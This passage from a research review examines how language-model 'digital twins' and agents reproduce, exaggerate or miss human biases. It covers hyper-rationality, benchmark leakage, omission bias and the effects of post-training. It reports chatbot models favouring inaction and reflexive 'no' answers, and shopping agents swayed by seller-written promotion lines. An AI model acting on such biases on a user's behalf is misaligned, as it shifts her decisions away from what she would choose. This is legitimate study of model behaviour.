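| DeepSeek V3-0324 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 11 |

All six models simulated people from the same dataset, so the people can't explain why one model reproduced twice as many effects as another. Overall accuracy can't explain it either, since it varied only from 67.8% to 72.0%. DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced four more effects than either V3 model, although both V3 models were slightly more accurate. The most accurate model is therefore not necessarily the one that best reproduces people's biases.

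A missing effect can mean several different things, as four of the tasks show.

**Probability matching** is the clearest case of hyper-rationality among the four. When the light is red 70% of the time, always guessing red is right 70% of the time, while guessing red on a random 70% of trials is right only 58% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Every model chose the better strategy for its twins, but only 30% of people did, so about 70% of people had a twin that used a better strategy than they did. Excessive uniformity alone would not produce this result. Most people did not use the best strategy, so a simulation that gave everyone the majority's behavior would have made the twins worse at the task.

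In anchoring experiments, people first compare an unknown quantity with an arbitrary number and then estimate the quantity. Those who start with a high number tend to give higher estimates. Here the quantity was the number of African countries, and the arbitrary numbers had almost no influence on the models, which often gave the correct answer, 54. Qwen 2.5 Max did so for 99.95% of its twins, Gemma for 99.3% and gpt-oss for 93%. A person who knew the answer would be equally unaffected. The result shows that these models gave their twins knowledge the real people may not have, but it shows little about how an arbitrary number would affect the models when they don't know the answer, as with the price of a used sofa.

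**Sunk cost.** A perfectly rational person would ignore money already spent, but people often persist with something because they have paid for it, such as sitting through a dull film because the ticket was expensive. In five of the six models the effect ran in the opposite direction, so that having paid made the twins less likely to persist. Counting this result as "not reproduced" is correct, but these twins were still biased, because having paid affected what they did next.

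**Vaccine refusal.** If a disease kills 10 in 10,000 children and a vaccine that prevents it kills 5 in 10,000, vaccinating halves the risk of death. Some parents still refuse because they would feel worse about a death they had caused than about one they had failed to prevent. Psychologists call this omission bias. In scenarios like this, roughly 45% of people typically refuse the vaccine. The refusal rate among the twins was 0.2% with Qwen 2.5 Max and with Gemma, 1.3% with DeepSeek V3-0324, 5.3% with gpt-oss, and 9.4% with DeepSeek V3.1, which is the highest of these rates and about a fifth of the human one.

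Low refusal rates could come from weighing the risks carefully or from a tendency to give the socially approved answer about vaccines. Peng and colleagues found signs of this tendency in their own twins, which also matched people less well on questions where one answer looks more respectable. Asking about an invented treatment with the same odds and no public controversy would help separate the two explanations.

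Results for other biases were similar to those for probability matching. The DeepSeek models were equally cautious whether risks were described as losses or as gains, whereas people's caution usually depends on the description. Only DeepSeek V4-Flash showed myside bias, the tendency to judge a case more favorably when it suits one's own side.

#### A group's bias and a person's bias

Even when the twins reproduce an effect, this doesn't show that they share the biases of the particular people they simulate. In 11 of the 16 experiments, each participant saw only one version of the problem, so the bias appears only as a difference between groups. Someone who saw only the high number in an anchoring experiment may have given a high estimate because of it, or may have given one anyway. The experiment can't establish whether she has the bias, so it can't establish whether her twin shares it.

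The other five experiments gave each person every version, so individual comparisons are possible in principle. But across the tasks generally, the twins did not match individuals well. Most of the correlations across people were below 0.30, and in about half of the tasks they were no higher than random answers could produce. DeepSeek V4-Flash may therefore give a population of twins roughly the right amount of bias while assigning much of it to the wrong people. That might be good enough for simulating a survey, but it is less acceptable in a delegate, which could make mistakes typical of someone other than its user.

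### The right order at the wrong level

Twins can also have the reverse problem, capturing how people differ from one another but placing everyone too close to the benchmark. Correlation doesn't detect this because it stays the same when every twin's score is shifted or rescaled in the same way. Suppose three people answer 30%, 50% and 70% of a set of questions correctly, and their twins answer 92%, 94% and 96% correctly. The correlation is 1, but every twin scores too high, by an average of 44 percentage points.

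Peng and colleagues give a milder example with two people who rate their lack of control at 2 and 4 on a seven-point scale. Twins with only demographic information might both answer 3, while twins with the full record might answer 3 and 5. The second pair of answers is in the right order, but each is still one point off. Similarly, in the real data for this question, the full record raised the correlation from 0.11 to 0.56 but accuracy only from 0.892 to 0.907.

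The TikTok figures show the same thing on a question where the twins erred toward more strategic behavior. Among 234 users, 53.0% of people and 78.2% of twins reported rating videos to influence later recommendations, and the correlation between person and twin was 0.56. That is the highest correlation these two percentages allow. It can arise only if every person who behaved strategically had a twin that did so too. The percentages then imply the rest:

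- About 124 people behaved strategically, and so did their twins.
- About 51 people did not, and neither did their twins.
- About 59 people did not, but their twins did.

The twins were right about three-quarters of the people, and all their errors were in the same direction. A delegate with this record would match most of its users' choices but would still make its users more strategic as a group. This was also the twins' best result, as the other correlations in the same study ranged from 0.08 to 0.21.

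All but two of the 392 twins reported rating Netflix titles strategically, compared with 54% of people. The correlation between the twins' answers and people's was only 0.08, but it could not have been much higher because almost all the twins gave the same answer.

#### When caution looks like distortion

The twins' answers varied less than people's in 154 of the 164 outcomes. Some of this reduction is what a good forecaster would produce, so it isn't necessarily further evidence of distortion. Someone who knows little about individuals does best by guessing close to the average for everyone. If her guesses have a correlation of 0.2 with the real answers, she minimizes her squared error when the standard deviation of her guesses is a fifth of that of the answers.

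Zhang and Ma found that, in every task, the higher a person's answer was, the more her twin tended to underestimate it or the less it tended to overestimate it. By the same reasoning, this is weak evidence that anything has gone wrong, because cautious guessing would also produce this pattern.

It matters whether the twins' answers cluster around the average human answer or the correct one, and the fee study found both. On a scale from 1 to 7, people rated the fairness of the fees 3.28 on average and the twins rated it 3.27, although the twins' ratings varied only half as much. A cautious forecaster's guesses would cluster around the human average in the same way. On the question of what the fees were for, a cautious forecaster would have expected people to be right about half the time, but the twins were right 99.9% of the time.

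### Whose twins are less accurate?

Twins tended to be more accurate for people with more education and higher incomes, and for people with moderate political views or moderately frequent attendance at religious services. To find these patterns, Peng and colleagues calculated each twin's accuracy across all the outcomes and trained a statistical model to predict it from the participant's demographics. They then changed one characteristic at a time in the model, such as education, to estimate how accuracy varies with it when the others stay the same. This analysis was exploratory, like the search for distortions in general.

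Peng and colleagues suggest that twins are more accurate for some groups because the training text represents those groups better. The way twins answer questions may also contribute. On questions of opinion, twins whose answers cluster near the middle will best match people with moderate views. On questions with a correct answer, twins that nearly always give it will best match people who give it too. In the fee study, a twin that gave all six fees correctly would perfectly match someone who knew them all, but would be wrong four times out of six about someone who knew only two. If people with more education do better on such questions, their twins will look more accurate even when the model answers the same way for everyone. Most of the 164 outcomes have no correct answer, however, so this could explain only part of the difference.

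## When do models reproduce human biases instead?

In some experiments, simulated people show a classic human bias at full strength, and occasionally they show one that the real participants lack. Peng and colleagues found an example when they tested 600 people and their digital twins for the default effect, the tendency to keep whichever option applies if one does nothing.

### A famous experiment and a less famous one

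Everyone answered two questions. One was copied word for word from an organ donation experiment that Johnson and Goldstein published in 2003. Some participants read that they were not donors but could sign up, and others read that they were donors but could withdraw. The other question came from a 2008 experiment on green electricity, in which the default was either the cheaper supplier or the greener one. Peng and colleagues changed the company names in that question.

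| | People | Twins |
|---|---|---|
| Organ donation, original wording | No default effect | Strong default effect |
| Green electricity, new company names | Clear default effect | No reliable effect |

The twins were wrong both times, in opposite directions. Their organ donation result would have looked correct without new human data, because it matched what Johnson and Goldstein's participants did in 2003.

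Peng and colleagues think the probable cause is leakage, which is why a famous experiment can't show that a model shares a human bias. A model could show the effect in the organ donation problem because defaults influence it, or only because it has read about the published result. To tell which, researchers need a new problem with the same structure, where only a model influenced by defaults would show the effect. They also need new human participants, since people today may not behave as people did in 2003.

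Another of the 19 studies fits this explanation. Earlier research had found that people share fewer false headlines after a reminder to think about accuracy. When Peng and colleagues tried such reminders with entertainment headlines, people showed no reliable improvement, but their twins improved markedly, as the earlier research would predict.

However, the two default experiments are harder to compare than they seem. Peng and colleagues call the green electricity problem novel, but it is a published experiment with new names, so the model's training data may include it too. If so, leakage would have to depend on how famous an experiment is, or on details such as names. The problems also differ in that green electricity costs the participant money, while agreeing to donate organs doesn't.

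The attraction effect, which people showed and the twins didn't, is a better test because the product descriptions were newly written. GPT-4.1, the model behind the twins, was almost certainly trained on text about the effect, which marketing researchers have studied since the 1980s. Training on text about a bias is apparently not enough to make a model show it in an unfamiliar problem.

Leakage can also make a model look more rational than it is. Texts that describe a classic trick question usually explain the correct answer too, and a model may have learned that answer instead of the mistake.

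### Preferences and beliefs

Whether models reproduce human biases also depends on the kind of question. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 16 questions from published research on human bias. Six were about preferences, such as how to trade off risk against reward or money now against money later, with expected utility as the rational benchmark. The other ten were about beliefs, such as how likely something is, with the laws of probability as the benchmark.

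Each model answered each question 100 times. Bini and colleagues counted an answer as human-like if it was irrational and matched what most people had done in the original research. One of the preference questions has two parts:

- You have been given $1,000. Choose between another $500 for sure and a 50% chance of another $1,000.
- You have been given $2,000. Choose between losing $500 for sure and a 50% chance of losing $1,000.

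In both parts, the sure option leaves you with $1,500 and the gamble leaves you with either $1,000 or $2,000. But most people take the sure option in the first part and the gamble in the second. GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro did the same in all 100 responses, while Llama 3 70B always took the sure option.

Over all 16 questions, these four models were more human-like about preferences and more rational about beliefs:

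| | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference questions with mostly human-like answers, out of 6 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Belief questions with mostly rational answers, out of 10 | 8 | 8 | 10 | 5 |

For example, all four preferred known odds to unknown odds every time, as people tend to. But none ever committed the gambler's fallacy, the belief that a run of heads makes tails more likely on the next toss.

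The contrast was larger in newer models. Compared with older models from the same companies, they were 23 percentage points less likely to give a rational answer about preferences and 41 points more likely to give one about beliefs. Larger models differed from smaller ones in the same way, by 33 and 24 points. The comparison by size is less reliable, because Bini and colleagues treat GPT-4o as a small version of GPT-4 without giving a figure for its size.

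Even the largest models did not estimate everything rationally. In a separate forecasting task, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro made almost perfectly rational predictions of the next value in a random series. But when they forecast five steps ahead, they overestimated how long a high or low value would last, as people do.

When Bini and colleagues told models to think of themselves as rational investors who use expected utility, the share of rational answers rose by only about 4 percentage points on preference questions and 3 on belief questions. On three of the preference questions, they also added a summary of Kahneman and Tversky's findings about human choice, with a warning to avoid the mistakes it described. This lowered the share of rational answers by 29 points compared with the simple instruction. Describing the human pattern may have made the models more likely to follow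 it.

#### How far the results reach

The models date from 2022 to 2024, so the trend toward human-like preferences may not have continued. The more recent studies of models' own gambles, described earlier, suggest that it hasn't for some models, since GPT-5.2 almost always took the gamble when the gamble had the higher expected value. The questions are also old and well known, so discussions of them in the training data could have pushed the models toward either the rational answer or the human one. Writers always describe the gambler's fallacy as a fallacy, but they often treat the common human choice about risk as understandable.

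The benchmark for preferences was sometimes stricter than expected utility theory. In the example with $500, Bini and colleagues counted only choosing the sure option both times as rational, but someone who enjoys risk could take the gamble both times without violating the theory.

#### Why this doesn't contradict the forecasting results

Bini and colleagues found that stronger models answered preference questions less rationally. This is compatible with Liu, Geng and colleagues' finding that stronger models predicted that people would choose more rationally, because Bini and colleagues asked the models which option they preferred, not what somebody else would choose.

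The studies also measured different things. Liu, Geng and colleagues compared forecasts with expected value, but the sure option and the gamble in the example above have the same expected value. A model could predict the choice of the option with the higher expected value whenever the two differ, and still treat gains and losses differently when the expected values are equal.

Reasoning may also explain some of the gap. Bini and colleagues used an answer format that required models to state their choice before writing any reasoning. In the forecasting study, the models were hyper-rational only when they reasoned first.

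Which result matters for an AI delegate depends on the delegate's job. A delegate meant to choose as its user would relies on a prediction of her choices. One that judges what would be best for her relies more on how the model itself chooses, so it may bring the model's biases into her decisions.

### Shopping agents

Some of those biases are much larger than the human ones. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, had 17 models shop in a simulated online store. Each agent had the pages of two similar products open and had to put the better one in the cart. In some trials, a line under one product's title described it as, for instance, a best seller or the top pick of Wirecutter, a product review site. Thirty people made 1,500 choices between the same products.

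The table shows how much each feature changed a product's chance of being chosen, in percentage points, for people and five of the models:

| | Seen first | Higher rating | Lower price | Added line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 7.7 | 43.2 | 32.4 | 30.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 |
| o4 Mini | 11.1 | 81.2 | 12.4 | 8.5 |
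| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 |

Cherep and colleagues conclude that the agents are strongly biased and more easily swayed than people in every respect they measured. The results for ratings and prices don't establish bias, though. The agents knew nothing about the user, and picking the better-rated or cheaper of two similar products is a sensible rule. An agent that always follows that rule will show a huge effect, while a group of people who care about different things or choose casually will show a small one, even if each person has good reasons.

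The order in which an agent sees the products is a better test, because order is unrelated to quality. GPT-4.1 Nano, a small and cheap model, nearly always chose the first product. Most of the other models showed no reliable order effect unless the two products had the same rating. In that case, 13 of the 17 models showed one, usually favoring the product they saw second. GPT-5 was one of the exceptions.

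Even an option's label can affect a model's choice. *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models* reports that, in one set of tests, Llama 3.1 chose the option labeled B in 77% of cases. The size of such effects varied with the model and the wording, so no single prompt can be relied on for every model.

Some of the added lines offered something of value, such as free shipping or a free second item, while "best seller" is weak evidence of quality. On average, the lines influenced eight of the models more than they influenced people and nine less, so the claim that agents are more easily swayed in every respect is too strong. The human figures are also imprecise, since only the effect of the added lines on people was statistically distinguishable from zero.

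When the two products had the same rating and price, the lines had a much larger effect, at 53 points for GPT-5 and 62 for GPT-4o. Cherep and colleagues did not test people under these conditions. A careful shopper might also let a small hint break a tie, but sellers write these lines and have an incentive to use any phrase they learn that agents reliably follow.

#### When the agent knows what the user wants

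Cherep and colleagues also gave six of the models a sentence about the user, such as "The user is on a tight budget." The stated preference then almost entirely determined what the agents bought. If the user valued expert recommendations, the agents almost always bought the recommended product and mostly ignored price and ratings, but if the user distrusted experts, the recommendation had almost no influence.

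Exaggerating a person's real preference is another kind of bias. Someone on a tight budget may still pay two dollars more for a kettle with much better reviews, but a delegate that always chooses the lowest price when the budget is tight will buy the cheaper one.

### Doing nothing and saying no

Digital twins usually showed much less omission bias about vaccines than people do, but in another set of moral choices, language models showed more.

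*Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. In the first study, GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1 responded to the same 22 problems as 285 Americans, according to *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* (Dolan, 2025). Thirteen were moral dilemmas, such as whether to report wrongdoing at work, and nine set self-interest against the good of a group. In the moral dilemmas, the models endorsed inaction more often than people did, even when acting would have helped more people.

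The effect was large in the problems about self-interest. For example, if you hate your job but it helps many people, staying is the altruistic choice and requires no action. When altruism and inaction coincided like this, the models chose the altruistic option 99.25% of the time on average, according to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*. When altruism required action, they chose it about half the time. People chose it about half the time in both cases.

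The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded. For example, if your roommate needs help while you are on an important call, a model might contradict itself by answering "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call and when asked whether you should stay on it. To measure this tendency, Cheung and colleagues adapted everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum and asked about both doing something and not doing it. The wording shifted people's answers by 4.6 percentage points on average, and the models' by between 9.8 and 33.7.

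These biases seem to come from training a model to be a chatbot. Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1: the chatbot, a version that had learned only to predict text, and Centaur, a version trained further on data from psychology experiments. Only the chatbot showed the biases strongly. This is good evidence about Llama 3.1, but Cheung and colleagues did not run the same comparison on the other models.

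Models show too little omission bias about vaccines and too much about other moral choices, possibly because post-training favors answers that seem responsible coming from a chatbot. Such answers would support vaccination but would not urge anyone to quit a job or confront a colleague. If so, neither result measures a general attitude to acts and omissions. The studies also used different models and tasks. The twins answered as particular people, whereas Cheung and colleagues asked models to advise people or imitate them in general. Giving both sets of problems to the same models, under the same instructions, would show how much these differences matter.

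Either way, a delegate could shift its user's decisions toward action or inaction. It might book a vaccination she would have refused and keep her in a job she would have left.

### The right bias at the wrong size

A model can also show a human bias more strongly or weakly than people do. To measure this, Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026) rebuilt 12 published studies as tests for simulated participants in *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation*. They scored 45 hypotheses that later research on people had supported, so that models would not be judged against findings that other researchers could not repeat.

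The researchers tested ten models with four kinds of prompt, from no description of the participant to a full backstory. Each of the 40 combinations produced 6,588 simulated participants.

The main score asks whether the simulation leads to the same conclusion as the human study. For each statistical test, Liu, Shang and colleagues estimate the probability that an effect is positive, negative or absent, once from the human results (h) and once from the simulated ones (s). The score is the probability that the two agree:

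agreement = h₊ × s₊ + h₋ × s₋ + h₀ × s₀

Suppose the human results make a positive effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely. A simulation with the same probabilities scores 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905. A simulation whose results make a negative effect 95% likely and no effect 5% likely scores 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025.

Average agreement ranged from 0.36 for GPT-OSS 120b without a description to 0.59 for GPT-5 Nano with a backstory, but agreement on individual tests tended to be either very high or very low. All 12 studies are published, and several are famous, so leakage doesn't guarantee that a model will reproduce a result.

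A second score compares the sizes of the effects:

size score = 1 − (average squared difference between human and simulated effects) / (the difference expected if they were unrelated)

A perfect match scores 1, and a simulation whose effects are unrelated to the human ones scores about 0. The best combination scored 0.29, and 32 of the 40 scored below 0.2. Even when the models reached the right conclusion, they predicted the strength of effects poorly.

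The framing effect is a leading example of a mismatch between simulated and human participants. In Tversky and Kahneman's original problem, 72% of participants chose a sure way to save some lives over a gamble that might save everyone. When other participants read the same outcomes described as deaths, only 22% chose the sure option. The simulated participants did not reliably reproduce the size of this shift, or even its direction.

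The size of the framing effect in people is uncertain, however. The original effect was about 1.05 in standardized units, while the later studies that Liu, Shang and colleagues cite in support range from 0.31 to 0.97. The size score uses the original figures as its reference, so a simulation that matched the smallest later estimate would lose points, although it might be closer to how people behave in general.

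Adding detail about the participant did not reliably help. Giving Gemini 3 Flash a backstory raised its agreement score from 0.50 to 0.67 on studies of individual judgment, but lowered it from 0.51 to 0.20 on strategic games. Several of the ten models, including GPT-5 Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5, are small, fast, low-cost versions, so the scores may understate what the strongest models can do.

### Losing one bias and gaining another

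GPT-4.1 was tested in both the twin study and the shopping study. As a twin, it did not show the attraction effect, although people did. As a shopping agent, it was 30 percentage points more likely to choose a product when a line of promotion or other information was added, compared with about 10 points for people. A delegate built on GPT-4.1 might therefore be less affected by decoys than its user but more affected by added promotion or other information. Only the twins were given a person's record, so neither study shows both differences in the same delegate.

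The user would have trouble noticing the exchange from her purchases alone. When the twins chose between two products, they matched their person's choice 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so many mismatches, a few caused by a sales line would not stand out.

Even specialists find it hard to predict which biases a twin will have. Peng and colleagues asked 68 people, mostly scholars and managers, to predict the results of five of the team's experiments. The predicted effects were consistent with people's actual behavior in all five experiments, but were wrong for the twins in three.

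## Where does the extra rationality come from, and can it be removed?

Researchers have proposed at least five causes of hyper-rationality: knowledge that the model can't set aside, reasoning steps that work out the right answer, training text from which editors have removed mistakes, post-training that rewards correct answers, and personal data too weak to shift the model's answers toward the person's. The evidence is much better for some than for others, and several may operate together.

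### Knowing too much

Experts often find it hard to imagine not knowing what they know, which economists call the curse of knowledge. Peng and colleagues suggest that digital twins have a similar problem. GPT-4.1 has learned what a resort fee is, so to simulate someone who doesn't know, it has to answer without using the definition. It also has to identify which people don't know.

*Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) compares how people and models judge the likely payoffs of games. The judgments of OpenAI's GPT-5 were closer to game theory than those of the earlier o3, but further from people's. Instructions could bring o3 close to the game-theoretic answers, but it was harder to get GPT-5 to judge games as a novice would. It may therefore be easier to instruct a model to show more skill than to show less, although two models are a small sample.

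However, models that know more are generally better at simulating people. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) tested 45 models on predicting how groups of people answered questions from 20 datasets. Among the eight models with comparable results, scores correlated at 0.94 with scores on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning. Many of the questions were about opinions, where knowing how people think helps and there is no right answer that a model could wrongly assume people know. The curse of knowledge is most plausible for questions with a right answer that many people miss, such as the one about fees.

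### Working out the answer

In Liu and colleagues' study, the models made hyper-rational forecasts about gambles only when they reasoned first. This is the best evidence that reasoning steps matter, since the models and gambles were the same with and without reasoning, and little else could explain the difference.

In a wider range of tasks, extra reasoning has made little difference. Hu and colleagues scored predictions so that 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than assuming that all answers are equally common. With more reasoning, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 40.8 to 39.5 and GPT-4.1's from 34.6 to 33.1, while o4-mini's rose from 27.8 to 29.0 and DeepSeek-V3's barely changed. Hu and colleagues suggest that reasoning forces an "overly rational deliberation" on questions that people answer by rules of thumb. They didn't test this, and because the changes were small, any such harm is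 probably limited to certain kinds of question.

Models may be more rational than people about gambles because expected value is so easy to calculate. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) reports that newer models are closer to risk-neutral in realistic scenarios and proposes that they have become better at applying an expected-value rule. Models that chose the cautious option tended to write that other considerations outweighed the riskier option's higher expected value. This explanation remains a hypothesis, partly because it assumes that the written reasoning reflects how the models made their choices.

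Writing out mathematics doesn't always bring a model closer to the benchmark. When Ge and colleagues asked conversational models to explain their choices between gambles, a one-sentence explanation usually made the choices more rational. The choices were often less rational with a mathematical explanation than with a single sentence. By contrast, more than half of the models trained for mathematical reasoning chose in much the same way whatever explanation the prompt requested. These models may work through a problem even when nobody asks them to, so it is hard to separate the effect of the reasoning from that of the training.

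### Edited text

Liu and colleagues suggest that edited training text may be another cause. Editing removes fallacies and mistakes from books, articles and blog posts, so a model trained on them may overestimate how rationally people think.

Nobody seems to have directly tested whether the extra rationality comes from edited training text. That would require training otherwise identical models on edited and unedited text. Some indirect evidence suggests that editing isn't the main cause. A base model, which has only learned to predict text, was trained on the same edited books and articles as the chatbot made from it. If editing were the main cause, the two should be about equally inaccurate at simulating people. In the largest comparison so far, the base models matched people's behavior better than the chatbots did.

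### Post-training

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made that comparison in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled Psych-201, a collection of transcripts from psychology experiments with about 208,000 participants and 26 million responses, and measured the probability each model assigned to the participants' actual responses.

Post-trained models made worse predictions than their base versions in almost every comparison, by an average of 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. These differences are small, but across four generations of Alibaba's Qwen models, the gap for instruction-following models grew from 0.02 to 0.04, 0.13 and then 0.16, even though the base models' predictions improved over the generations Binz and colleagues tested.

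Binz and colleagues found that a post-trained model's top guess about what a person will do is right less often than the base model's, so overconfidence alone can't explain the poorer fit. The gap was largest in experiments on language and on reasoning. For reasoning, they suggest that base models pick up human rules of thumb from text and that post-training then overwrites them with correct answers. This is again a hypothesis, because a model can predict people less well without erring toward the rational answer.

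*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) complicates this account with evidence about the direction of the errors. It compares how well 120 base models and their post-trained versions predict human decisions. The table shows how many times each kind of model predicted better, excluding pairs that failed a quality check.

| | Base model better | Post-trained model better |
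|---|---|---|
| Bargaining over several rounds | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion over several rounds | 32 | 4 |
| Price negotiation over several rounds | 25 | 1 |
| Two classic games, played ten times | 81 | 13 |
| Games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between gambles | 28 | 62 |

In the games played once, the post-trained models' predictions were closer to the Nash equilibrium, with an average correlation of 0.41 compared with 0.28 for base models. People's own choices in these games had a correlation of 0.62 with the equilibrium, so post-training made the predictions more accurate by moving them toward it. Post-training made predictions less accurate once players had a history together and began to retaliate or return favors. Even in bargaining, the post-trained models usually predicted the first round better, but the base models predicted better from the second round on.

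The result for gambles counts against the view that post-training alone produces the extra rationality, since Liu and colleagues found hyper-rational forecasts for gambles. An important difference between the studies is that Shapira and colleagues read off the probability that the model gave to each option, which left no room for written reasoning. For gambles, the extra rationality therefore most likely comes from the calculation that a post-trained model carries out before it answers, not from post-training in general.

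#### Why rewards narrow the answers

There is also a theoretical reason to expect some post-training to distort forecasts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a model learns to give answers that score well on a measure of what people approve of, with a penalty for moving too far from the base model. The ideal result of this training is

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β),

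where β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose a base model gives a 60% probability to taking a sure $40 and 40% to gambling, and that the reward for "gamble" is higher by 2β. The relative weights become 0.6 and 0.4 × e² ≈ 2.96, so the probability of "gamble" rises to 83%. The same arithmetic would favor the cautious answer if raters preferred caution.

In line with this theory, Hu and colleagues found that instruction training improved predictions by up to 40 points on questions where people mostly agree, but made them worse where people are most divided. However, they obtained the predictions differently, taking probabilities directly from base models but having instruction-trained models state percentages in words.

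Rewards may not cause reasoning models to choose by expected value, though. Ge and colleagues examined open models at successive stages of post-training and found no systematic effect from the reward-based or preference-based stages. They suggest that reasoning and conversational models diverge earlier, when they learn by imitating example answers.

They also fitted a theory of choice to each model's decisions, with separate numbers for attitude to risk, distortion of probabilities and consistency. The mathematical version of Qwen 2.5 was much more consistent than the conversational version, but the first two numbers were nearly the same. GPT-5.1 likewise resembled people on the first two but was far more consistent. If this is right, part of what looks like a more rational attitude to risk is only more consistent choice. But a different version of the theory fitted about as well and gave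 very different estimates of people's attitudes to risk. The human figures also pool 360 participants, so disagreement between people looks the same as inconsistency within one person.

All these comparisons of base and post-trained models use open models, because companies rarely release the base versions of their leading systems.

### Personal data that moves the twin the wrong way

A twin's prompt contains a great deal about one person, which ought to counteract the underlying model's own tendencies. Peng and colleagues describe this in Bayesian terms. The model without personal data supplies a prior, or starting guess, and the person's record should shift that guess toward her actual answer.

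On average, a twin's answers differed by 0.175 of the answer scale from those of the same model with no personal data, and by 0.252 from those of the person it simulates. On a seven-point scale, those are differences of about 1 and 1.5 points, respectively. Twins were closer still, at 0.132, to versions of the model that had only the person's demographics.

The personal data moves the model by a full point, although these distances are often read as showing that it barely moves the model. Little of that movement is toward the people being simulated. The generic model's accuracy of 0.734 puts it 0.266 away from them, and a shift of 0.175 brought the twins only 0.014 closer. Some of the shift was probably random, since the models ran at a setting that varies their answers. The rest must have mostly made the twins differ from one another without making them much more like their humans.

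The language model is only part of the reason the full record adds so little. Peng and colleagues' conventional statistical model needed only about 75 people's answers to a question to match the twins' accuracy, but it too was barely more accurate with the full record than with demographic data alone. Binz and colleagues found that adding details such as a participant's age, education and questionnaire results to the prompt improved or worsened models' predictions of that participant by at most 0.02 standard deviations. Their transcripts also contain the participant's other responses in the experiment, which may be more informative than any description.

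Weak personal data can leave hyper-rationality in place but can't create it. Peng and colleagues speculate that the hyper-rationality probably comes from the underlying model, and they leave this idea for others to test.

### Training on human choices

If post-training teaches a model to give correct answers, further training might teach it to give the answers people give. Centaur is the version of Llama trained further on psychology experiments from Psych-101, a smaller predecessor of Psych-201. Binz and colleagues tested it on experiments outside its training data, and its fit to people improved by 0.28 standard deviations on average. That is more than twice the average loss from instruction training, so post-training doesn't have to make models less human-like.

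Centaur did less well elsewhere. On Hu and colleagues' questions, it scored 8.5, compared with 16.6 for the ordinary instruction-trained version of the same Llama model, though both beat the base model. Centaur seems to have kept more of the base model's ability to predict divided opinion but gained less from learning to follow instructions. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also performed worse when built on Centaur than on GPT. Possible causes are the older Llama model underlying Centaur, the format of the prompts and the unfamiliar questions.

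None of these tests shows whether Centaur is less hyper-rational. A model can fit people better overall and still give too many correct answers to questions that people get wrong.

### Correcting the answers afterward

Another option is to leave the model alone and adjust its answers statistically. The simplest method is to ask some real people the same questions, find the twins' average error on each question and subtract it from every twin's answer. Zhang and Ma tried this with personality questionnaires, using part of the human sample to estimate the corrections. The corrections almost eliminated the differences between the average trait scores of people and twins, but hardly changed the correlations between individuals' answers and those of their twins, as expected from a uniform shift.

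They also tried a method that reshapes the twins' answers to match the whole distribution of human answers, but this lowered the correlations, probably because the twins' answers bunch together. If 80 of 100 twins answer 4 and people's answers are more spread out, the method has to move some of those 80 to other answers, with no basis in the answers for choosing which ones. A more elaborate correction that combined the twin's own answer with the average error did reduce the errors in individual trait scores.

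*SYN-DIGITS* (Fan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes a more ambitious approach that uses the relationships between questions. Suppose that twins who like two older science-fiction films also tend to like a new one. The method learns this pattern from the twins and applies it to people's real ratings of the older films to predict how each person will rate the new one. The predictions can be accurate even if the twins' individual ratings are wrong, as long as the pattern also holds for people.

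The researchers tested it on 500 users of a film-rating site. Predictions taken directly from the twins had an average correlation of 0.35 with the real ratings. Adding each user's ratings of other films to the prompt raised this to 0.41, and the best version of the new method reached 0.52 using the same ratings. On 13 kinds of twin built from Twin-2K-500, the best method improved the correlation by 11% to 417%. The largest percentages may reflect weak starting points, since a rise from 0.05 to 0.26 would be an increase of 420%.

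This is the most promising result for individuals, but it isn't yet a remedy for hyper-rationality, because correlation can improve while every prediction remains too close to the benchmark. The method also needs twins that disagree with one another. When 99.9% of them choose the correct definition of a fee, the method has almost no pattern from which to learn who would get it wrong.

Fan and colleagues' separate method for groups gives some twins more weight than others so that the mixture matches known human results. It reduced the mismatch with the distribution of human answers by 46% to 57% on film ratings and opinion surveys. Reweighting can't produce a mistake that no twin makes, so any such mistake would have to come from the artificial respondents that the method also adds to the mixture.

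### More thinking, or more randomness

Thinking harder about the person, rather than the problem, may not help a model predict her mistakes. In *OmniSimulator*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned on the thinking mode of several Qwen3 models that were simulating users of a short-video platform. This brought little or no consistent improvement and sometimes made the predictions worse. The written reasoning consisted mostly of generic justifications and shallow guesses.

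Chen and colleagues then trained small models on 9,881 examples of reasoning with a fixed structure, which covered the user's recent interests, her fatigue and whether she was choosing deliberately or at random, among other things. A larger model wrote the reasoning, and they kept only the examples that ended in what the user had actually done. This training raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter model by 34%. Training on real behavior may provide much of that benefit even without the reasoning.

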